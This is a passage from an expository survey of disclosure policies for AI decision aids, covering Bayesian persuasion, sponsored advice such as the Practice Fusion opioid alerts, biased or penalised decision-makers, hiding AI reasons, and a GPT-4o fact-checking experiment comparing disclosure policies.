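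This kind of sponsorship has happened in medicine. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* (2020) describes how Practice Fusion, a medical records software company, admitted taking kickbacks from a major opioid company in exchange for using its software to influence prescriptions. Practice Fusion had asked for nearly $1 million to create a pain alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. The opioid company's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it. The Department also alleged that drug companies chose the guidelines behind some alerts, drafted some of the wording and set the criteria for when a doctor would see one. Such criteria are a policy for showing or withholding advice, with a threshold chosen by the sponsor.

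Legal commissions can have the same effect. Gao and Ma (2026), in *Recommendations with Costly Verification*, mention online shops that promote the listings that earn them more, and rating agencies paid by the issuers of the securities they rate. They add that a platform may also push a new product to collect reviews for its algorithm.

An employer and its staff can also weigh errors differently. A bank that earns 4.5 on a repaid loan for every 5.5 it loses on a default has a threshold of 0.55. Its officer may have a higher one if her manager blames her for defaults and she never hears about the good customers she turned away. The bank's threshold may well be the better one, and the "loss" in the table is then a loss only by her standard. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026) uses the running example of a marketplace that sends fraud warnings to merchants.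 The platform cares about buyers' trust in the whole site, while each merchant weighs the cost of verifying an order against the risk of fraud on it, so the platform will probably want some orders verified that the merchant would rather ship unchecked.

A compliance target can push the designer's threshold above the officer's. Suppose a regulator allows no more than 10 percent of the bank's new loans to default, and the bank wants to lend as much as it can within that limit. Its best cutoff is 0.8, since assessments above 0.8 average 0.9. The officer would also want to approve the applications between 0.7 and 0.8, and she loses 0.005 per application by missing them, a ninth of what full disclosure would give her.

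### Why advice can't leave a sophisticated person worse off

In every row of the table, the officer's gain over having no tool is at least zero. This holds for any signaling scheme, whatever the designer wants, provided that she is a *sophisticated receiver*, meaning she knows the policy and draws the right inference from what it shows and what it doesn't. After each signal she picks the best action for her posterior, so she does at least as well as she would with her default action. Her default action earns the same on average as it would without the tool, because her posteriors average to her prior.

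She may also get no more than this floor. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider a firm that decides how customers may try out its product. The trial that is best for the firm convinces some customers that the product would not suit them and leaves the rest with barely enough reason to buy it. They suggest that a car salesman might tell some buyers not to buy a certain car, which makes the others willing to pay more for it. They conclude that the firm extracts all of the consumer's surplus, even though everything she has learned is true.

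The floor also doesn't protect anyone other than the decision-maker. The prosecutor's investigation leaves the judge exactly as accurate as before, but it sends 30 innocent people to prison. The floor is an average over cases, with each outcome valued as the decision-maker values it.

Pan and colleagues prove that the floor still holds under one common departure from Bayes' rule, in which the receiver underweights evidence. She acts on a belief equal to α times the correct posterior plus (1 − α) times her prior, where α is between 0 and 1. If this belief leads her to switch actions, the correct posterior favors the switch even more strongly, so she never makes a switch she should have avoided.

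Such a person can even do better than a perfect Bayesian. Suppose an officer with α = 0.5 and a prior of 0.5 faces the vendor who earns a fee per approval. She approves only if the evidence justifies a posterior of at least 0.9. A vendor who knows this will recommend only the top fifth of applications, which average 0.9, and she gains 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 per application, while a Bayesian officer gains nothing from the same vendor. Full disclosure would give the skeptical officer only 0.025, since she would then approve only the applications above 0.9.

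The proof fails for a person who overreacts to evidence. Suppose an officer moves twice as far from her prior as the evidence justifies, and so treats an average of 0.6 as 0.7. The vendor can recommend every application above 0.2. She approves 80 percent of them, at an average loss of 0.1 each, and would have been better off without the tool. Kamenica and Gentzkow conclude that if persuasion systematically harms people in practice, limited rationality may be at work. Not knowing the policy has the same effect. Doctors who took Practice Fusion's alerts for neutral advice could not allow for the influence of a sponsor they didn't know about.

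It is hard to predict whether a person benefits when the designer understands her biases. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a receiver who gives evidence a fifth of its proper weight gets a payoff of 1/3 from a sender who knows this and nothing from one who wrongly assumes that she is Bayesian. If she instead gives it a third of its proper weight, she does better with the sender who doesn't know, getting 0.3 rather than 0.25.

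### Checking the advice

A person who suspects the designer's motives may be able to check the advice. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that when the judge sees the incriminating result, even a little extra evidence would raise her payoff, because the prosecutor has left her indifferent between convicting and acquitting. But Gao and Ma show that tools that make checking easier can leave the person worse off.

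In one model, a platform knows the quality of a risky product and earns more if the consumer takes it than if she takes a safe one. The platform commits to recommending the risky product only when its quality is above a cutoff. The consumer can accept the recommendation, reject it, or find out the true quality at a cost that varies from person to person. The platform's best cutoff is low enough that it recommends some products that consumers would be better off without.

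The loan desk example shows how cheaper checking can backfire. Suppose the vendor again earns a fee per approval, and his tool can only recommend approval or stay silent. Half the officers are too busy to check. The other half can look up the exact assessment at a cost of 0.04 per application. If the vendor recommends every application above 0.5, checking a recommended application saves an officer 0.04 on average, which only equals the cost, so no one checks. All officers approve 50 percent of applications and gain an average of 0.025 per application they receive.

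Now the cost of checking falls to 0.01. To keep the careful officers from checking, the vendor would have to raise his cutoff to about 0.61, and he would get approvals on only 39 percent of applications. He gets more approvals by lowering his cutoff to 0.4. The careful officers then check every recommendation and approve 30 percent of applications, while the busy officers approve 60 percent, for an average of 45 percent. The careful officers' gain rises to 0.039 after the cost of checking, but the busy officers' gain falls to zero, so the average gain over all officers falls from 0.025 to just under 0.020.

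In Gao and Ma's explanation, the platform keeps its standards up to win over people who are close to checking. Once checking is so easy that these people will do it anyway, the platform has less reason to keep up its standards for the rest. Whether easier checking leads to more false recommendations depends on how the difficulty of checking varies in the population. It can do so when a few people find checking very hard, or when the population mixes sophisticated and naive consumers. The effect also requires the platform to commit to a recommendation policy in advance. If it decides case by case after seeing the quality, easier checking never increases false recommendations. Commitment makes a sender's signals credible in this theory, but here it also lets the platform stop trying to persuade the people who will check.

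### Closer goals can mean less information

As a designer's goals approach the user's, the designer may reveal either more or less. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove this for a sender and a receiver, and also prove that the sender always does at least as well when their preferences are closer. When the receiver reacts to information more as the sender would like, he has more to gain from informing her, but he also needs less evidence to get the action he wants.

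Only the second effect occurs in the courtroom example, where the prosecutor wants convictions regardless of guilt. His preferences differ most from those of a judge who convicts only when certain, and with her his best investigation reveals the whole truth and clears all 70 innocent defendants. If she convicts at a 0.75 probability of guilt, his best investigation clears 60 of them, and at 0.5 it clears 40. At 0.3 she convicts on the prior alone, so he doesn't investigate.

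In their lobbying example, by contrast, a politician sets a policy between 0 and 1 and wants to match the socially best level, which she doesn't know. A lobbyist decides how revealing a study to commission. His ideal policy is α times the socially best level plus 1 − α times a fixed point above 1. Each side's loss grows with the square of the policy's distance from its ideal. The lobbyist's best study reveals everything if α is above one half and nothing if it is below.

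Under full disclosure, the politician's choice moves one for one with the truth, and with no information it doesn't move at all. The lobbyist wants it to move by α, so he picks whichever comes closer to that. The location of his fixed point doesn't affect his choice. He would like policy to be higher on average, but honest signals can't raise that average, just as they couldn't raise the loan officer's average credit limit. So if a bank has the same kind of squared loss and wants every limit to be $1,000 higher than its officer would set it, it should show her every score, since hiding any would only make the limits less accurate.

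Curello and Sinander look for conditions under which closer goals reliably lead to more disclosure. A vendor who faces officers with unknown thresholds bunched around a typical value will reveal more if he starts adding a fixed fraction of the officer's expected payoff to his own, because better information raises that payoff. But if he cares most about officers when their prospects are poor, he may reveal less, because good news raises an officer's prospects and bad news lowers them, and he dislikes that spread. Curello and Sinander note that it is natural to care about people in this second way, so a designer's sympathy for his users doesn't guarantee that he will tell them more.

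A quota can help the person it restricts. *On the benefits of being constrained when receiving signals* (2021) studies a decision with two states and two actions, where limiting how often the receiver can take the sender's preferred action forces the sender to reveal more. Suppose the law capped convictions at 40 per 100 defendants, and the prosecutor preferred convicting the guilty to convicting the innocent. He would seek convictions for all 30 guilty defendants and only 10 innocent ones, and the judge would reach 90 just verdicts instead of 70.

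### A cap on what she can gain

A judge with one yes-or-no question gains nothing from a sender who wants the same answer regardless of the truth. Yachbes and Tardos ask how much a person can gain from such a sender if she has many questions. In their model, an AI knows the answers to n yes-or-no questions and wants the user to say yes as often as possible, while the user wants to get as many right as possible. She knows the prior probability of every combination of answers. Let R0 be the number she expects to get right by herself, and R the most she can expect to get right under a scheme that is optimal for the AI. Yachbes and Tardos prove that R is at most (n + R0)/2, so the AI's best scheme removes at most half of her expected mistakes.

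Let p be the prior probability that the answer to a given question is yes, and let P be the sum of these probabilities over all questions. Like the judge, the person says yes only when her posterior is at least one half, so the probability that she says yes to a question is at most 2p, or 1 if 2p is greater than 1. M is the sum of these upper limits over all questions.

1. On each question, count one point if she is right and one point if she says yes. If the true answer is yes, the total is 2 or 0. If it is no, the total is 1 whatever she says. So the expected number of right answers plus the expected number of yeses is at most n + P.
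2. The AI can always use a simple decoy scheme. It draws a second set of answers at random from the prior and shows her both sets without revealing which is real. Each is equally likely to be real, so she says yes wherever at least one of them has a yes. This happens with probability 2p − p² on each question, which is never less than halfway between p and the ceiling.
3. The AI's best scheme gets at least as many yeses as the decoy scheme, so at least (P + M)/2. By step 1, this leaves her at most n − (M − P)/2 right answers.
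4. M − P equals n − R0, the number of mistakes she would expect to make unaided. Her right answers therefore number at most n − (n − R0)/2, which is (n + R0)/2.

Since she can get at least half the answers right by herself, R is never more than 3/2 times R0.

When the questions are independent, she gains nothing, because the AI can run the prosecutor's scheme separately on each one and reach every ceiling. If the answers are correlated, a signal about one question also reveals something about the others, and the AI may fall short of its ceilings. She gains at most one right answer for every yes the AI fails to get. Yachbes and Tardos also cover nearly independent cases. If every combination of answers is at least 95 percent as likely as it would be under independence, she can gain at most 5 right answers in 100.

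Yachbes and Tardos construct a prior with six questions but only six possible combinations of answers. Unaided, the person expects to get 3.1 answers right. The ceilings add up to 5.8 yeses, but correlations between the answers limit the AI to 5, and she gets 3.9 right. The ratio is 39/31, or about 1.26, which rules out 5/4 as a general limit. The true limit lies between that ratio and 1.5, and they leave its exact value open.

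These results cap what she can gain, but they don't guarantee that she gains anything. R is her best outcome among the schemes that are optimal for the AI, so she may get less if there are several. She is only guaranteed to do as well as she would without advice, and when the questions are independent, that is also the most she can get. The cap also assumes that the AI wants a yes whatever the truth is and that it has no competitors. If a designer's aims partly overlap with hers, she can get more than half of what full disclosure would add. The loan officer got three quarters when the designer's threshold was 0.55.

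## Why would a designer who shares the person's goal withhold advice?

In the simplest model, a designer who wants the same thing as the person has no reason to hide anything. Suppose the bank and the loan officer both want to approve an application whenever its chance of repayment is at least 0.7, and the AI's assessments are again uniform between 0 and 1. With full disclosure, the officer's average gain is 0.045 per application. If the tool instead hides every assessment between 0.6 and 0.8, the hidden applications have an average repayment chance of 0.7, so she is indifferent between approving and rejecting when she sees a blank screen. Her gain falls to 0.040 because she can no longer approve only the better half of that group.

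No other policy can beat full disclosure here. If the officer sees the exact score, she can work out which vaguer message it would have produced and do whatever she would have done after that message. The general result is the easier half of a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s. One signal is more informative than another, in Blackwell's sense, if someone could produce the second by adding noise to the first. A person who follows Bayes' rule never does worse with the more informative signal, whatever decision she faces. Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that a designer should reveal an AI score in full if the designer and user have the same payoffs and the user updates correctly.

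Hiding scores can lead to worse decisions even when the scores look irrelevant. An officer who knows nothing else about an applicant rejects at every score below 0.5, so hiding those scores doesn't change her decision. But an interview might give her a good impression of a kind that is three times as common among people who repay as among people who don't. If she sees a score of 0.45, the impression raises her estimate to 0.71 and she approves. If all scores below 0.5 are hidden, she starts from their average of 0.25, the impression raises her estimate only to 0.5, and she rejects the same applicant.

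Shared goals are enough for full disclosure, but they aren't required. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the lobbyist wants a different policy from the politician but still reveals everything when their goals are close enough. Catonini and Stepanov (2023) give a more general condition for full disclosure, stated in terms of the two parties' utility functions, and show that it holds under some assumptions economists commonly make when one party acts on another's behalf.

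A well-meaning designer therefore needs some further reason to withhold advice. Economists have found several in the way people respond to it.

### Advice that is costly to overrule

McLaughlin and Spiess consider a judge who must jail or release a defendant before trial. She and the designer agree on how bad each mistake is, but she suffers an extra penalty if she releases someone against the algorithm's advice and he then offends. The penalty may come from an institution. For example, a doctor who causes harm after departing from a recommended procedure attracts more scrutiny than one who followed it, and a manager who hires against a negative assessment has more to explain. The loss from jailing a harmless defendant is a, the loss from releasing one who offends is b, and the penalty is d.

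| Judge's decision | Loss if he would not offend | Loss if he would offend |
|---|---|---|
| Jail | a | 0 |
| Release, when the algorithm advised release | 0 | b |
| Release, when the algorithm advised jail | 0 | b + d |

Let p be the probability that the defendant would offend. The judge's expected loss is (1 − p)a if she jails him and p(b + d) if she releases him against the advice, so she releases him if p is at most a/(a + b + d). If a and b are both 1, this threshold is 1/2 with no penalty and 1/3 with a penalty of 1. The penalty therefore keeps a defendant with a 40 percent risk in jail when the algorithm advises jailing him, even though the judge and the designer agree that releasing him would be the smaller risk. A penalty of 1 for jailing a harmless defendant against advice to release him raises the threshold to 2/3 when the algorithm advises release.

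The same numbers follow from loss aversion. Suppose that the judge compares each outcome with the one she would have gotten by taking the advice, and that doing worse matters twice as much to her as doing better. McLaughlin and Spiess show that she then behaves exactly as if d equaled b.

If the tool can only recommend one of two actions, the designer should usually recommend jail less often than he otherwise would. He can also add a neutral message for uncertain cases. This would help even a judge who feared no penalty, because three messages carry more information than two. If the tool displays a risk score, an explicit recommendation adds no information, so the designer should leave it out. But the judge may still read a score of 60 percent as advice to jail. The designer can then only respond by hiding some scores, which can only reduce the judge's information.

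In one of their examples, the judge and the algorithm each have a private signal, uniform between 0 and 1, and the probability that the defendant would offend is the average of the two. The algorithm doesn't know the judge's signal, so its risk score runs from 25 to 75 percent. A judge who faces no penalty releases whenever the two signals add up to at most 1. If she faces a penalty of 1 whenever the score is above 50 percent, she releases those defendants only if the signals add up to at most 2/3. The table gives the expected number of mistakes in 10,000 cases, counting harmless people jailed and offenders released.

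| Scores the judge sees | Mistakes without the penalty | Mistakes with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,750 | 3,750 |
| All | 3,333 | 3,488 |
| All except those from 40 to 60 percent | 3,360 | 3,405 |

Hiding the borderline scores adds 27 mistakes if the judge fears no penalty but removes 83 if she does. A score of 51 percent gives her almost no more information than a score of 50 percent, but it triggers the whole penalty, so hiding it removes a large distortion.

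That advantage depends on a penalty that switches on at 50 percent. McLaughlin and Spiess also allow penalties that grow in proportion to the predicted risk of the mistake. With such a penalty on each mistake, a score of 51 percent barely distorts the judge's decision, and in the same example hiding the borderline scores does nine times as much harm as good. If the penalty comes from an employer's own audits, the employer can stop punishing people for overruling the tool and show every score.

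The distortion can also outweigh the value of the algorithm's information. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings, any tool that must recommend one of two actions leads to worse decisions than no tool. This happens when the penalties are very high and the algorithm has much less information than the person who is afraid to overrule it.

### People who misweigh the score

Dreyfuss and Hoong drop the penalty and instead allow the person's beliefs to be wrong. The officer has the same payoffs as the designer, but she may overweight or underweight the score, or make some other systematic error, as long as a higher score never lowers her estimate. She will then decide differently from a Bayesian with the same evidence for some combinations of score and private impression, which Dreyfuss and Hoong call *disagreement regions*. A good policy shrinks these regions.

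The skeptical officer from the previous section gave evidence half its proper weight. Her disagreement region runs from 0.7 to 0.9, where she rejects applications that a Bayesian would approve. She did better with the fee-earning vendor, who recommended only applications above 0.8, than with exact scores. A designer who shares her goal would choose the same cutoff and tell her only whether the score is above 0.8, so nobody could tell from the policy which designer she had.

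Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that if the officer departs from Bayes' rule and the designer knows her private information, his best policy is a two-way split of this kind, which always beats showing the exact score. A skeptical officer is indifferent at the lowest score that convinces her, and any higher score is stronger evidence than she needs. The designer can therefore pool the higher scores with some just below that point, and she will approve cases that she should approve but would reject if she saw the exact score. He can keep lowering the cutoff until it reaches the correct one or the pooled evidence is only just enough to convince her. An officer who gives evidence at least four sevenths of its proper weight will follow a split at 0.7, the correct cutoff, and so will make the same decisions as an unbiased officer.

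An officer who overreacts is easier to help. If she moves twice as far from her prior as the evidence justifies, she approves at any score above 0.6. A message that tells her only whether the score is above 0.7 fully corrects her decisions, because she rejects by default and a "yes" is more than enough to persuade her to approve.

Two messages may not be enough if the decision involves more than two states. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that a sender can replace any scheme with plain recommendations, but their proof assumes a Bayesian receiver. De Clippel and Zhang (2020), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, show that this result can fail for people who overreact to evidence. One of the rules they consider squares the probability of each message in each state before applying Bayes' rule. Suppose applicants are equally likely to repay on time, repay late or default. The tool sends message X for everyone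 who will repay on time and half of those who will default, and message Y for everyone else. After either message the correct chance of default is 1/3, but an officer who squares the probabilities puts it at 1/5. If she approves whenever the chance of default is below 30 percent, she approves after both messages. If the tool instead sends "approve" in place of both messages, she learns nothing, her estimate stays at 1/3, and she rejects. De Clippel and Zhang find that recommendations remain sufficient with two states, as long as stronger evidence always moves her belief further.

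In practice the designer doesn't know what the officer made of the interview, and one cutoff has to serve every case. Officers with a very good or very bad impression ignore the message, and those in between follow it. Raising the cutoff changes both what the message recommends and who follows it, since a "yes" becomes more convincing and a "no" less so. Dreyfuss and Hoong show that the best cutoff is close to the *AI-only boundary*, the score above which a Bayesian who saw only the score would approve. The result requires that small changes in the cutoff barely affect who follows the message, and that approving at the boundary is worth about the same among followers as among everyone. Their bound on the error contains an unspecified constant, so a designer can't use it to work out how close the approximation is in his own case.

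The second condition holds exactly if the AI already knows everything the officer knows. The officer may then count the same evidence twice. In the earlier example, the scores are 90, 60 and 20 percent and the threshold is 50 percent. Suppose a poor impression leads the officer to halve an applicant's odds of repayment, although the score already reflects whatever she noticed. If she sees a score of 60 percent, she halves odds of 3 to 2, arrives at 43 percent and wrongly rejects the applicant. If she sees only that the score is above 50 percent, she starts from 75 percent, the average of 90 and 60. She then halves odds of 3 to 1, arrives at 60 percent and approves.

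The theorem about the AI-only boundary compares two-way splits only with each other. Whether the best split works better than showing the exact score depends on how people err, and the experimental results are mixed. Loan specialists in Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment did better with a split at this boundary, while Agarwal and colleagues found no benefit from coarsening in a fact-checking task.

Double counting may justify hiding the advice altogether. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models the benefit of advice as the value of what the AI adds to the person's knowledge, minus a penalty for combining the two badly. The result depends on the overlap, which is the fraction of the AI's information that the person already has. If the overlap is low, advice helps even a person who double-counts. If it is intermediate, advice from a weak AI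 makes her decisions worse, and the designer should withhold it until the AI is good enough. If it is high, advice never helps her, and as the AI improves, the best arrangement goes straight from the person deciding alone to the AI deciding alone. However, Amin and colleagues take the AI's signal as given and compare only these arrangements. A coarser signal might make advice helpful in some of the cases where they recommend withholding it.

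### Advice that stops people from looking

A doctor who sees a risk score can still order tests, and the score affects whether she does. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, model a Bayesian who receives advice without effort, then decides how much effort to put into investigating, and then acts. The effort equals the expected reduction in her uncertainty from investigating. They judge advice by the quality of her final decision and leave out her effort, since an employer often sees only the decision.

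Their test uses a function G, which gives the average payoff of the doctor's final decision for each belief she could hold after the advice, if she then investigates as much as suits her. Advice replaces her prior with several possible beliefs that average to it. If G is convex, its average over those beliefs is at least as high as G at the prior, so no advice can lower the average quality of her decisions. If G is not convex, then for some prior there are two beliefs that average to it and over which the average of G is lower than G at the prior. An AI with two possible messages can produce those two beliefs.

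Problems with two states always pass the test, whatever the payoffs and however many actions are available. A belief is then a single number between 0 and 1. If the doctor investigates, she starts inside a range of beliefs and stops at one of its two ends. Her starting point affects only the odds of reaching each end, so G is a straight line across that range. Outside such ranges she acts at once, and G is the payoff of the best immediate action, which is a convex function of her belief. Replacing parts of a convex curve with straight lines between their ends leaves it convex. So this effect cannot make a loan officer's decisions worse on average if the officer only wants to know whether the applicant will repay.

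With three states, the guarantee fails. In Chen and colleagues' example, treatment helps severe patients a great deal, helps low-risk patients a little and harms patients with a contraindication. The AI identifies every severe case but cannot tell the other two groups apart. The table describes 1,000 patients. The numbers treated without advice come from the standard formula for how a person investigates in this model.

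| Patients | Number | Payoff per patient treated | Treated without advice | Treated with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 100 | 3 | 86 | 100 |
| Low-risk | 300 | 1 | 133 | 0 |
| Contraindicated | 600 | −3 | 9 | 0 |

The total payoff falls about 18 percent, from 364 to 300. Without advice, the doctor tests patients because they may be severe cases, and the tests also find many low-risk patients who would benefit from treatment. Once the AI has removed the severe cases, a test can at best find a patient who would gain 1, in a group where two thirds would lose 3. Testing is no longer worth its cost, so she treats none of them. Chen and colleagues call this *concentrated shutdown*.

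The doctor prefers to have the advice. Without the AI, she is left with 120 after subtracting the equivalent of 244 for the effort of testing, and with it she keeps the whole 300. In this example, only a designer who cares about the patients but not about her effort has a reason to withhold the advice, and that designer doesn't quite share her goal. When entropy measures the cost of investigation, as it does here, advice can never make her worse off overall. Chen and colleagues give an example with a different cost function in which advice worsens both the decisions and her overall payoff.

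An AI that could separate the low-risk patients from the contraindicated ones would also solve the problem. The doctor would treat 400 patients correctly, and the total would reach 600. Chen and colleagues prove that wherever some harmful signal exists, making advice steadily more informative can first worsen decisions and then improve them.

The losses can be much smaller than in this example. If the doctor only sorts cases into categories, entropy again measures her effort, and all categories matter equally, advice never lowers the quality of her decisions. If the stakes are unequal, advice can lower it only when there are at least four categories. Chen and colleagues consider a triage desk with three categories worth 30 each and a routine one worth 5. Advice that makes the routine category seem more likely draws attention towards it, and the quality of decisions falls by only 0.6 percent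 while effort falls by almost half.

### Hiding the AI's reasons

A designer may also show the AI's verdict but withhold the reasons for it. *Attribution and Persuasion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can make a Bayesian more likely to follow the advice. In a simplified version of the paper's medical example, a radiologist examines two places on a scan. An abnormality means disease in one place and is noise in the other, but she isn't sure which is which. She and the AI may each overlook an abnormality (a failure of *attention*) or misjudge which place matters (a failure of *comprehension*). Neither sees an abnormality that isn't there.

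Suppose that each place has a 40 percent chance of being abnormal. The radiologist notices 60 percent of abnormalities and correctly identifies which place matters 80 percent of the time. The AI notices 90 percent of abnormalities and identifies the place that matters 70 percent of the time. The radiologist sees an abnormality on the left but believes that only the right side matters. She therefore puts the chance of disease at 37 percent and decides that the patient is healthy, but the AI disagrees.

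If she can see the AI's reasons, her response depends on what they are. If the AI found an abnormality on the right that she missed, then both places are abnormal, disease is certain, and she changes her mind. If it saw only what she saw and judged that the left side matters, her estimate barely moves, to 38 percent, because she is the better judge of that, and she keeps to her decision.

If she sees only the verdict, she has to average over the two explanations. Given these skills, about 40 percent of such disagreements come from an oversight of hers and the other 60 percent from a difference in judgment. She therefore estimates the chance that the AI is right as 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.38, or about 63 percent, and follows it every time. Li and colleagues call this the *averaging effect*. It is stronger for people who often overlook things, because they are more ready to suspect an oversight.

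Following the AI more often does not make her more accurate. With these numbers she is right in 77 percent of the disagreements if she sees the reasons and 63 percent if she doesn't, as one would expect from Blackwell's theorem. For hiding the reasons to improve decisions, Li and colleagues need a further assumption, and they suggest career concerns. Skilled experts often have good grounds to overrule the AI, so less skilled ones overrule it too, even when it is right, to look skilled. If the designer hides the reasons, skilled experts defer more often, so less skilled ones can follow good advice without looking unskilled. The designer could also let experts consult the AI in private, so that no one sees whether they deferred.

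They also argue that an expert who can inspect the AI's evidence may rely on it instead of checking for herself. If she sees only a verdict she disagrees with, she has more to gain from another test, and the extra tests can make her decisions more accurate. Chen and colleagues likewise find that making advice easier to interpret can make decisions worse.

### When a biased person should still see everything

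A person's errors do not by themselves justify withholding advice. *Inform and Persuade* (Bißbort, Heyen and Shayegh, 2026) studies an expert who cares only about the interests of the person he advises and who chooses how accurate her evidence will be. She chooses between a safe and a risky option, and she either overlooks some of the consequences or updates her beliefs wrongly. Moderately informative evidence can leave her worse off than none, but full disclosure is still best as long as the distortions are moderate and monotone, meaning roughly that stronger evidence still moves her further in the same direction.

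The January 2026 version of the paper, *Inform and persuade*, illustrates the problem with vivax malaria. A course of drugs can clear the parasite from the liver but endangers patients with an inherited enzyme deficiency. The clinician can order a spot test of intermediate accuracy or a highly accurate laboratory assay.

Suppose 20 of 100 patients have the deficiency, and the drugs harm each of them 19 times as much as they help each of the others. Taking the drugs is then worthwhile only if the risk of deficiency is below 5 percent, so without a test everyone refuses. A mediocre test clears 80 patients, 6 of whom have the deficiency, so a cleared patient's risk is 7.5 percent and a Bayesian would still refuse. A patient who moves one and a half times as far from her prior as she should puts her risk at about 1 percent and accepts. If all 80 cleared patients do this, the drugs produce 74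 units of benefit and 114 of harm, which is worse than no test. With a perfect test, only the 80 patients without the deficiency take the drugs, and the same overreaction does no harm.

De Clippel and Zhang's main result helps explain why. The graph method from the courtroom example still works for many biased people. The method requires that the person's belief after a signal depend only on the prior and the correct posterior, through a *distortion function*. The designer graphs his payoff at each correct posterior, given what the person will do with her distorted one, and pulls the string tight over the graph. Underweighting and overweighting evidence both meet this requirement. Neglecting overlap between pieces of information does not, because two pieces of evidence that repeat each other can justify the same correct belief as two independent ones and still lead this person to a different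 conclusion.

The skeptical officer approves only when the correct posterior is at least 0.9. The gain is therefore zero below 0.9, jumps to 0.2 at 0.9 and rises to 0.3 at certainty. If the tool could find out for certain who will repay, the string would run straight from zero to 0.3. At 0.9 its height would be 0.27, above the corner's 0.2, so revealing the truth would be best and no posterior would fall inside her disagreement region.

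In the persuasion framework that Bißbort and colleagues use, full disclosure means revealing the true state. An AI tool can rarely be certain of the state, so a loan tool that discloses everything reveals only its score. If the scores are uniform, a fifth of them fall between 0.7 and 0.9, where the skeptical officer makes the wrong decision, and a two-way split does better than showing the score. As the AI improves, its scores move towards 0 and 1, so fewer fall in that range and the designer gains less from hiding them.

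## How is the best disclosure policy found, and how did it perform with people?

Each model in the previous section gives the best policy for one particular way of misusing advice. A designer rarely knows how users misuse advice and can't try every possible policy on them. Agarwal and colleagues instead measure one curve and use its shape to find the best policy.

### One curve in place of a theory of the user

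The method covers yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a statement is true, and it requires a calibrated AI. It has three steps.

1. Show people the exact AI assessment x on many cases, and record how often they are right at each value of x. This share is V(x).
2. Look at the shape of V. If the designer shows every assessment, people's accuracy is the average of V over those assessments. If he pools several of them, it is V at their average. When V is convex, curving upwards like a bowl, showing is at least as good as pooling for any group of assessments. When part of V bulges upwards, pooling the assessments around the bulge can be better.
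3. Compare V(x) with the accuracy of the AI alone, which is x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Where V(x) is lower, the AI should decide the case by itself, if the organization and the law allow it.

Suppose people who see an assessment of 50 percent check carefully and get 75 percent of cases right, while people who see 40 or 60 percent check less and get 70 percent right. A designer with equally many cases at 40 and 60 should show "50 percent" for all of them. This pooling keeps the number calibrated and raises accuracy by 5 points. Agarwal and colleagues expect accuracy to bulge in the middle like this where advice strongly discourages effort. If people instead under-react most to extreme assessments, the designer should show the moderate ones and pool the extremes at each end.

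This is the graph method from the courtroom example, with measured accuracy as the designer's payoff. Because the AI is uncertain, the designer can still choose only among mean-preserving contractions of its assessments.

A designer would never have a reason to take a case away from a Bayesian user. The user could always follow the AI's advice, so V(x) would be at least as high as the AI's own accuracy everywhere. Where the measured curve is below the AI's accuracy, people are making some mistake with the advice, and the designer doesn't need to know which one.

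### The assumption behind the curve

The curve can predict the results of untried policies only if it stays the same when the policy changes. Agarwal and colleagues therefore assume that a person's accuracy after a signal depends only on the probability the signal conveys. Under this assumption, the wording has no effect, and a pooled signal that averages 70 percent leads to the same accuracy as a signal of exactly 70 percent.

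The assumption holds for a Bayesian whose own evidence is independent of the AI's once the truth is fixed, so that among true statements, and likewise among false ones, her evidence is no stronger when the AI's assessment is high. It also holds if she searches less when the screen shows a more confident assessment, or if she consistently gives the AI's evidence too much or too little weight. It usually fails if she and the AI draw on the same evidence, as in the earlier example of a person who privately knows everything the AI knows.

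### Fact-checking with GPT-4o

In July 2024, Agarwal and colleagues recruited 1,501 people online, chosen to resemble the US adult population, and had each judge 30 statements. The statements came from FEVEROUS, a database of claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia passages and labeled as supported or refuted. About 65 percent were true. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, without internet access, whether each statement was true. They recorded the probability it gave to the word "true" and calibrated that probability using the share of statements with similar scores that were true.

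Participants saw the statement, the AI assessment and a link to a Google search. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy. After each answer they learned whether the statement was true.

They got 73.5 percent right, and the AI alone would have gotten 73.3 percent, but people and the AI did well on different statements. When the AI's assessment was 50 percent, no better than a coin toss, people were right 62 percent of the time. When it was below 33 percent or above 69 percent, people were less accurate than the AI, even though they could see its assessment. At an assessment of 24 percent, for example, calling the statement false is right 76 percent of the time, but people were right 73 percent of the time.

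The measured curve was close to convex, and a statistical test found no evidence against convexity, so pooling was not expected to improve accuracy. For example, if the designer pooled equal numbers of statements assessed at 24 and 81 percent, people would see an average of about 52 percent and judge about 63 percent of the statements correctly. With the exact assessments, they judge about 76 percent correctly.

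People put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI's assessment was 100 percent than when it was 50 percent. The curve was still convex despite this drop in effort, which fits the theorem of Chen and colleagues that, when there are only two possible states, advice can't worsen a rational person's decisions by discouraging effort.

### Predicted and measured accuracy

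The researchers used the curve to calculate the best policy with automation and the best policy without it, along with three simpler ones. In September 2024 they tested all five on 2,000 new participants, who judged eight statements under each policy, in random order. Every signal was a probability, to keep wording from affecting the results.

| Policy | Statements the AI decides | What people see on the rest | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
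|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure with automation | Below 33% or above 69% | Exact assessment | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| No disclosure with automation | Up to 39%, or 68% and above | Only their average, 57% | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| Full disclosure | None | Exact assessment | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Stoplight | None | 24%, 57% or 81% | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| No disclosure | None | Only the overall average, 65% | 67.3% | 68.9% |

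When people had to decide every case, showing them the AI's exact assessment raised their accuracy by about 3.5 points. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its assessments on the remaining ones added only 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from zero. The gain was small because the AI was unsure about those cases, and V is nearly flat over that range.

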